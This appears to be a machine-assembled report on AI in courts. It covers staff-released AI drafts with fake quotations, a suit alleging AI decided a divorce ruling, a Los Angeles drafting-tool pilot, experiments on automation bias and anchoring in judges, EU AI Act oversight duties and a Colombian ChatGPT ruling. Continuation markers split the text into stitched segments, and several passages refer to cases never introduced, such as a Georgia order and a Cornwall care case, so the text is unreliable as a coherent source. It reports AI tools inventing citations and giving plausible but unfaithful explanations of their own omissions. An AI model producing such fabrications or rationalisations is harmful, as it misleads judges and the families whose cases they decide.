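In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the court's record of a case. A teachers' union had brought the case, according to Wingate's letter (2025), and it led to a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action until the court can consider it properly. The court published an early draft of the order that had skipped the usual review, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Between them, the two judges' orders misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

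Both judges say their staff released the orders by mistake. If so, these cases show that a court needs a way to stop staff from publishing a draft before anyone has reviewed it, not that careful reviewers miss AI's errors. In both cases the litigants found the errors, which they were well placed to do because a company knows better than a judge's assistant what it has and hasn't said.

Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit in his corrected opinion, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. So fake quotations don't necessarily mean the result was wrong, but the parties couldn't know whether it would stand until he had redone the work.

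The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts forwarded both letters to the Senate. The office has heard of other incidents but doesn't systematically track them nationally, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In its interim guidance, the office cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.

### A lawsuit over a ruling allegedly made by AI

In his own Nevada divorce, T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, made a more extreme claim, that AI had decided the matter on its own. He had filed five motions, which Judge Mari Parlade denied together because they lacked a heading that the court's rules require in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said that his motions did contain the heading, just not in capitals. He took this as proof that AI, not the judge, had read them.

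That is weak evidence, because a clerk in a hurry could have missed the heading, and capital letters are more likely to cause errors in a simple text search than in a language model.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court in Nevada. Judges are immune from such lawsuits even if they act wrongly or maliciously, unless the act wasn't judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI isn't a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 the court rejected this argument, holding that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, and dismissed the case permanently. It didn't need to decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the main passage and adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she had.

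The lawsuit was not a strong test of the question. It was at least the tenth Phillips had brought in federal court over events in the state courts, and he had won none of the others, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

Under the ruling, a litigant who suspects that a judge handed a decision to AI has to appeal rather than sue the judge, though the ruling is not an endorsement of the practice. An appeal works well against a visible fault, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but it is much harder to use against a fluent decision that the judge never really considered.

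### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

Some courts are buying software that writes drafts for judges. One such tool, Learned Hand, summarises the documents in a motion and can draft a ruling using samples of the judge's writing. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that two of California's most important courts are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research reports. One of them, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, began its pilot in February 2026.

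The pilot started with half a dozen civil judges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. It will run into early 2027 and cost a little over $300,000. The judges will mostly use the software on civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class-action settlement. The contract also mentions possible later use in criminal courts, for applications after a conviction.

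Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind Learned Hand, says courts in ten states use it. The Michigan Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. Some of those could be family cases, but the Los Angeles Times doesn't mention any family or probate judge who uses the software.

In Los Angeles, the software drafts tentative rulings, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue against them. This lets the parties point out a mistake before the ruling becomes final, whereas in Georgia the fake cases were discovered only on appeal. But Los Angeles judges don't have to disclose that they used the software, so the parties may not know to look for the kinds of mistakes it makes.

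The court requires judges to "review and edit" each draft before they adopt it. A judge could meet this requirement by changing a few words, and a good draft may not need any changes, so the number of edits wouldn't show how carefully the judge had read it. The court would learn more by deliberately leaving an argument out of some drafts and counting how many judges noticed.

Neither the court nor the company seems to have published any results from the pilot yet.

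### Is the software like a law clerk?

The court defends the pilot by pointing out that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafts, while the judge still makes the decision. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, uses the same comparison to argue against it, saying that even a law clerk's suggested ruling greatly influences a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. He worries that an AI draft will do the same. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, also said that the draft becomes a reference point even for a judge who doesn't adopt it.

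Both describe anchoring. Neither has evidence from Learned Hand, and experiments on people who see advice before they decide are a better guide than either opinion. But if they are right, the law clerk comparison isn't very reassuring, because it shows only that courts already accept this influence from people.

The comparison also leaves out important differences. A judge can ask a law clerk why he ignored an affidavit and get an answer from someone who remembers reading it. A language model asked the same question will produce a plausible reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the omission. A judge who works with the same clerk for a year also learns where the clerk is careless, but the developer can update the software at any time, which may change the kinds of mistakes it makes.

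Another problem is that a draft imitating the judge's style will be easier to mistake for her own reasoning, though it will save her time on rewriting. In the Cornwall care case, the expert's reports were easier to question partly because they didn't sound like her own writing.

A judge can limit anchoring by deciding first and then asking for a draft, as Xavier Rodriguez does in Texas. This loses part of the software's benefit, because the judge has to read the motion before the software can help with the ruling. Judges who sign lawyers' proposed orders often decide first too. For them, the main risk is that the order gives false or incomplete reasons for a decision they have already made.

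### Checking what is there and what is missing

Anyone with a legal database could have discovered within minutes that the two cases in the Georgia order were fake. But searching by name alone isn't enough, because a real case may have the same or a similar name. Lynch's first filing cited a 2008 case called *Reynolds v. Reynolds* that doesn't seem to exist, while Shahid relied on a real *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2015. Lynch's later brief cited an invented *Miller v. Miller*, and one of the two page references in that citation led to a real criminal appeal involving someone called Miller.

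A real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for takes longer to catch than an invented one, because a reader has to open the case to see the problem. Lynch also cited *Blasingame v. Blasingame*, a real divorce appeal that has nothing to do with notice by publication.

Klapper says Learned Hand checks every sentence of a draft against its sources and provides links so the judge can do the same. If it works as he says, this should make both of these checks faster. It is less clear how it would help with facts the draft leaves out. Suppose a draft order in a case like Shahid's cited only real cases, all correctly, but didn't mention that the husband still had his sister-in-law's phone number. Every link would work, but the missing fact could decide whether he had searched hard enough for his wife.

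The table gives rough times for a draft with 15 citations and 20 statements of fact, based on 300 pages of documents from the parties. It assumes two minutes to look up a case, ten to read the relevant part, three to check a fact and two to read a page.

| Fault in the draft | How the judge can find it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up every citation | 30 minutes |
| Wrong fact | Compare each fact with the document it comes from | 1 hour |
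| Real case that doesn't support the point | Read the relevant part of every case | 2.5 hours |
| Missing fact or argument | Read everything the parties filed | 10 hours |

Klapper, a former law clerk, told the Los Angeles Times that some cases had waited almost a year because he couldn't find five free hours for the motions. A judge who uses the software still needs those hours if she reads everything to check for omissions. If she doesn't read everything, she is trusting the software to have picked out what matters.

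Software that rarely leaves anything out can still cause this problem often. If a ruling depends on 20 facts and arguments, and the software has a 2% chance of omitting each one, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. This assumes the omissions are independent, but they may cluster in long or badly written filings, which are common when people have no lawyer.

The judge can check for omissions with less work by asking the parties, who already know what the ruling should cover. Each side could give the court a one-page list of the facts and arguments it relies on most, and the judge could compare the lists with the draft. If the winning side has written the order, the other side could have a few days to object before the judge signs. This would delay some orders slightly, but Shahid's side could have raised the fake cases then instead of on appeal. Asking them would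 help less when the losing side has no lawyer and doesn't know which facts matter, and it wouldn't help at all if a husband had notified his wife only through a newspaper and she never saw the notice.

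## Experiments on how people and judges use algorithmic advice

Researchers can test how advice affects decisions by giving it to some people and not to others, or by putting deliberate errors in it. Most of these experiments concern criminal cases, and many use members of the public instead of judges. No published experiment seems to have given family or probate judges deliberately wrong advice. The nearest evidence comes from the Colorado trial with child protection teams and a trial in Pakistan, in courts where some judges hear family disputes.

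### Seeing wrong advice before or after deciding

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three criminal cases. In each case, participants read seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. This rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

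One group, chosen at random, saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. These are the results for the third case:

| Response when the AI was wrong | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 37% | 66% |
| On reviewing the AI's rating, gave the correct answer | 34% | 43% |
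| On reviewing it, accepted the wrong answer | 20% | 14% |
| On reviewing it, chose "medium" | 46% | 43% |

Of the people who judged before seeing any advice, 66% answered correctly. Those who had already seen the wrong rating did much worse, which suggests anchoring. But judging first gave little lasting protection. After the group that judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% answered correctly, and the remaining difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

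Few people accepted the wrong rating outright. Far more chose "medium", which counts as an override even though the witnesses supported a different rating. A court that counted only acceptances would overestimate how well its reviewers had handled this error.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which had wrong ratings. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who saw the wrong rating before judging gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who hadn't yet seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80. When reviewing the wrong ratings, about 30% of each group gave the correct answer in all three cases, so judging first again made no difference in the end.

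In the first experiment, correct advice helped participants who saw it before judging the case. It had no measurable benefit in the second, but Agudo and colleagues had made those cases easier by removing ambiguous statements, so participants may not have needed help. Advice that contradicted clear evidence still influenced them. Evidence in contested family cases is seldom that clear, which might make the influence stronger, although judges have more time and more reason to be careful than paid online participants.

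### The Dane County trial

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk-scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment on real court decisions. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The tool uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

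Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation if the case number was even and withheld them if it was odd. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases for analysis. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the data to compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations:

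| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Person missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it, and showing it added only about six percentage points. Without this comparison group, the county would have known only that the judge agreed with the recommendation 75% of the time, and might have mistaken that for heavy reliance. The 95% acceptance rate for Spain's VioGén is hard to interpret because it lacks such a comparison.

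The score hardly changed how often the judge required bail, but it changed which defendants had to pay it. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the score and 43% without. When the recommendation was release on a promise, the judge required bail in 11% of cases with the score and 15% without.

It is harder to tell whether these were better decisions. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a promise who then misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have returned anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind, because nobody knows what a person who had to pay would have done otherwise. But the cases were divided essentially at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would return on a promise alone. If the judge released fewer of these people on a promise, more of them must have faced bail.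 The change in the error rate is therefore

change in errors = change in (released on a promise and missed court) − change in (released on a promise and returned)

In the published counts, the first share rose from 23.1% to 23.3% and the second fell from 51.6% to 51.1%, so the error rate was about 0.8 points higher with the score. The margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so the score could still have produced a useful improvement, though not a dramatic one.

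Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes. They estimated that the score alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. So the judge was probably right not to follow the score more often.

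Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. The score had no substantial effect on racial differences. These are interim results from a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months.

### Judges who depart from the score

In field studies without random assignment, judges also often override risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research, nearly all of it from American criminal courts, in *Man and Machine*. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects and that there is no sign of over-reliance so far. They mistakenly report that the judge in Dane County agreed with the score in 70% of cases when the judge could see it, but that figure is for cases in which the judge couldn't see it.

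Whether an override helps depends on the judge's reasons, and extra information helps only if the judge can tell which facts matter. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who set bail and found that some improved on the algorithm. Those judges were more likely to detain people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether they will misbehave.

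In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac studied a score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A defendant's age, job and marriage were associated with more lenient departures from the score, while Black defendants received longer sentences. The researchers' simulation suggests that always following the score would have put fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. Agudo and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more influenced by a high-risk prediction when the defendant was Black and by a low-risk prediction when the defendant was white. Human discretion can therefore widen a racial gap, although workers in Allegheny County kept the gap there narrower than the tool alone would have.

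The conclusion that judges don't over-rely on scores needs qualifying, because a small average effect can hide serious mistakes in the few cases where the score is badly wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also leave out software that writes or summarises documents. A judge can weigh a risk score against the file, but she may read a summary instead of part of the file.

### Judges with a language model in Pakistan

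In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a language-model assistant with 1,559 sitting judges in 118 Pakistani trial courts. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, which uses retrieval-augmented generation to search Pakistani judgments and statutes. One group of judges received access to JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. A second received access and a general course on technology and law, and a third took only the general course.

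Judges trained on the tool used it about four times as much as judges who had access but took only the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. The researchers estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing seems to have improved slightly.

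This is good evidence that the tool can help courts handle more cases. But appeals are a weak test of over-reliance, because a mother may be unable to afford one or may never learn that a summary left out her evidence. A language model also did part of the writing assessment. Experts validated that method, but well-written text can still be based on a factual error.

### Does deciding first help?

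Agudo and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers that favour deciding before seeing the algorithm's advice. In Green and Chen's, participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were the most accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people chose healthier ingredients for meals, and those who decided first followed wrong advice less often.

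These results don't fully agree with those of Agudo and colleagues, whose participants judged well at first and then lost most of that advantage. The experiments used different tasks and screens, so they can't show why the results differ. For a court, the safest reading is that deciding first gives the judge an independent view, but there must also be a safeguard against her abandoning it without a good reason.

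Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide and using the AI only as a second opinion, with a third party to examine disagreements. If the judge's and the software's answers differed in one case in ten, a third person would need to examine only those cases. The extra work might be acceptable for maintenance calculations, but this check would miss any error that appeared in both answers.

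### Do explanations help?

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it can also make all advice more persuasive. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted an AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding and tests a different kind of explanation.

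Researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole using altered records of real defendants. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts. Exactly half of the recommendations were right, so following them gave no advantage.

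| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | not applicable | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy gap between races, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between sexes, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

The chart didn't improve overall accuracy, and the small fall in agreement could be due to chance. Someone who ignored these recommendations would agree with about half of them, so even worthless advice had some influence.

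Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer because the gaps between groups shrank. But the gaps could have shrunk because people made more decisions. If a completely unbiased participant has a 60% chance of being right about anyone, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 27 points with four decisions about each race, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. The reported gaps follow this pattern closely. The researchers say a simulation before the study showed that the different numbers of decisions wouldn't distort the results, but having everyone make the same number in each condition would be a much better test.

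When participants denied parole, they were also right more often with the chart (63%) than when they decided alone (45%). That percentage is unreliable too when someone makes eight decisions and denies parole in only a few. The chart also made the software harder to use. When asked which group the bias harmed, participants were right only about 60% of the time.

Courts should still explain which facts a tool used, whether or not the explanation makes the judge more accurate, because a parent needs to know those facts to dispute them.

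### Do warnings, training or written reasons help?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict reoffending, then showed them a computer's prediction and told them the computer was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their answer in only 7% of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Knowing the accuracy rate may have made them cautious, but they had also made their own prediction first, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The bias chart in the parole experiment, another kind of warning, had no clear effect on agreement.

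There is better evidence for training, but it mostly covers how judges use a tool, not whether they catch its errors. In Pakistan, training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check. This should expose them to fewer invented cases, but it wouldn't necessarily help them notice when a summary leaves something out.

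None of these experiments required people to write down why they followed or overrode the advice. The effect of such a requirement would probably depend on which decisions it covered. If a judge must explain only her overrides, accepting the advice becomes the easier choice. Prison officials in Catalonia face a similar imbalance with RisCanvi, which scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, because a second person must approve any change to the score. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the score only 3.2% of the time. The approval rule may contribute to this low rate, but so may heavy workloads or real agreement.

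Requiring reasons for every decision would remove the imbalance, but a busy judge could paste in the tool's reasons. It might be better to require judges to name one piece of evidence that supports the decision and doesn't come from the tool. An experiment could compare these rules by randomly assigning judges to one of them and giving the judges both correct and incorrect advice.

### How the design of a trial changes the answer

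A trial may find that a judge ignores advice because of how researchers presented it. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model three ways this could happen:

| What the judge experiences | Possible response |
|---|---|
| She sees the score in only some cases | She ignores it so that she treats all cases consistently |
| The tool labels many people high risk | She stops responding to the label because she can't act on every warning |
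| She learns that the tool has made mistakes | She trusts it less in later cases |

In the first model, a judge might follow the score only if she sees it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that showed it to her in half of them would then find no effect, even though showing it in every case would change her decisions. Raji and Liu point out that the Dane County trial included only one judge, who saw the score in only half the cases. The modest effect found in that trial might therefore understate the effect of using the score in every case. They tested these ideas in simulations, which can show that the problem is possible but not that this judge behaved that way.

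The judge could also have learned from the score and applied the same reasoning when it was missing. The two groups would then look alike even though the score had affected both. Assigning each judge either to use a tool or not, as in Pakistan, reduces this problem, though judges may still talk to each other. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial of the same score in four Utah counties, which assigned defendants instead, so that each person stayed in the same group after another arrest. Utah judges made these decisions from electronic files without a hearing, and the researchers could see everything the judges saw.

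In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, one rating in three was wrong and clearly contradicted the witnesses. Such frequent, obvious errors should keep people alert, whereas a court tool that is rarely wrong might produce more automation bias.

### What applies to a judge deciding about a child

The anchoring results probably apply in family courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite controlled experiments that found anchoring in professional judges, and nothing about family law would obviously prevent it.

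The size of the effect is much less certain. The Dane County judge chose quickly between two options, with a score that was less accurate than the judge. A contested parenting case may last for months, both parents can dispute the evidence, and the judge has to explain her decision. Those features should make errors easier to catch, but they help less if the judge relies on an AI summary of records she has no time to read.

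Researchers could use the Dane County method to test a risk score on judges in child protection cases, counting how many children came to harm after staying at home. But the method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. In Dane County, the arrested person wasn't supposed to know whether the judge had seen the score. The assumption may not hold in a care case, because parents would need to see the score to challenge it. A mother who read that she was "high risk" might accept help, or agree to an order she would otherwise have fought.

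Even a successful trial would cover only part of the judge's decision. Missed court dates and broken arms are clear outcomes, but a child can be physically safe at home and still do badly there, or be safe in foster care and suffer from losing her family. A score could therefore improve a judge's predictions of injury without improving decisions about where children should live.

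## Rules on human review and explanation

Many rules already depend on family judges catching an AI tool's errors, but nobody has measured how well they do this. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It imposes duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them, such as a court that uses a drafting tool. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems.

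### Which court tools are high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case (point 8(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*). In recital 61, the European Union (2024) excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category and says that people must still make the final decisions.

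Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk and has one of four limited purposes. These are doing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has finished, finding patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make. A system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their behaviour, doesn't qualify. Providers decide whether their own systems are exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that no authority checks this before the system goes on sale.

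The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for these categories in May 2026. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, along with one that picks out precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts. An ordinary search engine for case law is not high-risk. Software that sorts new claims into categories such as contract or inheritance is exempt, but would lose the exemption if it also recommended whether the court should accept a claim.

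Two of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with the cases described earlier. The Commission treats transcription of hearings as outside the high-risk category, while acknowledging that mistakes in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights. It also excludes software that builds a chronology from the evidence, on the grounds that it only organises the material, although choosing which events to include involves judging which ones matter.

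Another exemption, which makes more sense, lets software compare a judge's draft decision with the file and list facts that the draft doesn't address. By then the judge has formed her own view, and the tool helps her find omissions, which are the hardest faults for her to spot.

### A questionnaire, a drafting assistant and a chatbot

The table applies the categories to three tools from earlier sections. None of them is in the European Union, so the entries show how the Act would probably treat them if they were.

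| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's safety questionnaire | Outside the Act | People wrote its fixed scoring rules, so it isn't an AI system under the Act |
| The same questionnaire, scored by a model trained on past cases | Uncertain | It might only help manage cases, but if it helps the court interpret facts it is high-risk, with no exemption because it profiles parents |
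| Learned Hand, used by judges in Los Angeles | High-risk | It drafts rulings from the facts and the law |
| AVA, Alaska's probate chatbot | Not high-risk | It informs the public and doesn't assist a judge |

The questionnaire would fall outside the Act because it uses fixed rules instead of a trained model. But a parent wrongly rated as low risk is in as much danger whichever method produced the rating.

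The court would have to tell AVA's users that they are talking to a machine, but the duties for high-risk systems to test accuracy and arrange human oversight wouldn't apply. Yet no official reads AVA's answers before people act on them, so it arguably needs testing more than a tool whose output goes to a judge.

Spanish police run VioGén. A separate entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén is high-risk if its scoring method counts as AI.

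A court could set up a general chatbot such as Microsoft's Copilot to write judgments, although Microsoft doesn't sell it specifically for that purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must normally help, for instance by explaining the system's known limitations. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The court could then be responsible for showing that its drafting tool works but lack the information to do so.

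### What a provider can do about a judge's psychology

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output.

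According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They compared the Act's duty on automation bias with psychological findings on its causes, and concluded that the law puts the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over those causes than the court. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the court controls the judge's workload, training and working conditions. Neither controls how tired or conscientious the judge is on a particular day.

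The maker of a drafting tool could link every statement to its source, or hide the proposed result until the judge has entered her own, but it can't give her more time to read the file. Under Article 26, the court has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The article doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and other deployers should still have to address the causes they control. Their reading is plausible because Article 14 would achieve little if a court could give a well-designed tool to a judge who had no time to check it.

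Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning on the screen is not enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective and many useful measures don't raise awareness. A lighter workload, for example, may reduce automation bias without making the judge more aware of it.

They also see a danger of under-reliance. Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, a cautious provider might encourage reviewers to reject too many of the system's outputs, which would harm users and the people affected.

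### Proving that a reviewer relied too much

One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a judge who accepts a wrong draft may simply have agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier think rerunning the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect lawyers to rely instead on psychologists who examine the conditions of the review, including what the reviewer knew about automation bias and how long each decision took.

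Time stamps could prove that a judge didn't read a draft properly, for example if she approved 40 pages in three minutes. But somebody would still have to show that the draft was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is possible in legal proceedings, because there is no independent record of the right outcome. An outcome can be checked only through another legal procedure. That is true of a decision about where a child should live, but not of a fixed inheritance share.

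The two researchers suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Ideally, organisations would test their own reviewers, but the researchers doubt that lawmakers would require this for every high-risk system. Requiring it only of courts and other public bodies with serious powers over families would cost less and seems easier to justify.

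Enforcement will fall mainly to national authorities. The European Union gave its central AI Office new powers in 2026 over systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but excluded systems for the administration of justice. Several member states haven't yet appointed the authorities they need, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a court might break the rules without risking a fine.

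Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the automated score had decisively shaped the lender's decision, even though a person had formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could follow all the AI Act's oversight rules and still make a decision that counts as automated. If the same reasoning applied to a family court, having an official approve each risk score wouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22 when the score almost always determined the outcome.

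### The new dates and the right to an explanation

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them for systems listed in Annex III, including those for courts.

| Date | What applies to a court |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Measures on AI knowledge for staff, under weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation in Article 86 |
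| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk categories, human oversight in Article 14 and deployers' duties in Article 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The 2030 date, which could matter most, depends on when a tool first came onto the market or into use, not on when a particular court adopts it. If a drafting tool made for courts is already on the market in November 2027, a court that adopts it in January 2028 may still have until August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly. A tool that first comes onto the market in January 2028 must comply at once. Companies often replace the language model inside a product, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a new model is a significant design change.

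The Omnibus also weakened the training duty. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right covers decisions with a human in the loop. The European Union has not amended or postponed the article.

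The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally applies now, but the rule that makes court tools high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A parent could argue that Article 86 already covers any tool listed in Annex III. The court could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The court's argument seems stronger because the exemptions in Article 6(3) don't apply yet either, so the parent's reading would temporarily let people demand explanations about minor sorting tools that will later be exempt. No court seems to have decided the question.

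Even if the parent is right, she may have trouble using the article. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case and the provider's duty to give the court the information it would need for a good explanation both start only in December 2027.

### Colombia's ruling on a judge who used ChatGPT

A Colombian case shows what a court can require of judges without a special AI law. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a claim by a mother living in extreme poverty. She wanted her autistic son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his care and to pay for his transport. A local court ruled largely in her favour. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld that decision and included in his judgment the questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers.

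The Constitutional Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had reached his decision before using it. The main evidence was the order of his written judgment, which set out his position, the law, an earlier ruling and his solution before the part on ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of when he decided, because a judge could consult a chatbot first and still write the judgment in that order. Earlier drafts and the time of the chat would be better evidence.

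The Constitutional Court corrected the result, but apparently for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT. The local court had ordered the insurer to pay only for trips to certain therapy sessions, and the appeal judge had kept this limit. The Constitutional Court extended the order to all the trips the child needs for his treatment.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, summarised what the ruling requires. A judge who uses AI to help with a decision must:

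- tell the parties that he used it and show that he knows how to;
- describe how the tool works, including its limits;
- show what information he used and where it appears in the decision;
- explain why he needed the tool;
- verify that the output is accurate and fits the case.

The appeal judge had named ChatGPT and copied out the exchange, but the Constitutional Court considered this only partial disclosure. Some of the information he included was also imprecise. He did protect the family's privacy by not entering their personal data.

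Part of the verification duty looks unrealistic. Judges must make sure that the system's training data are recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia, but they can't inspect the data behind ChatGPT and can only check its answers.

When an AI tool was neither designed nor authorised for Colombian courts, judges may ask it what the law is but not how to resolve a case. In a maintenance dispute, for example, a judge could ask which kinds of income a statute counts, but not how much the father should pay. This rule protects the judge's role more than accuracy, since a chatbot can invent a statute when asked about the law. The Constitutional Court recognised that checking the answers might take more work than the tool saves.

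If AI decides a case without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid. A lesser breach doesn't necessarily invalidate it. In T-323, the appeal judge did not fully meet the disclosure and verification standards, but his use of ChatGPT didn't invalidate his ruling. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs a judgment or the software's creator should answer for its errors. Under T-323, the duties fall on the judge.

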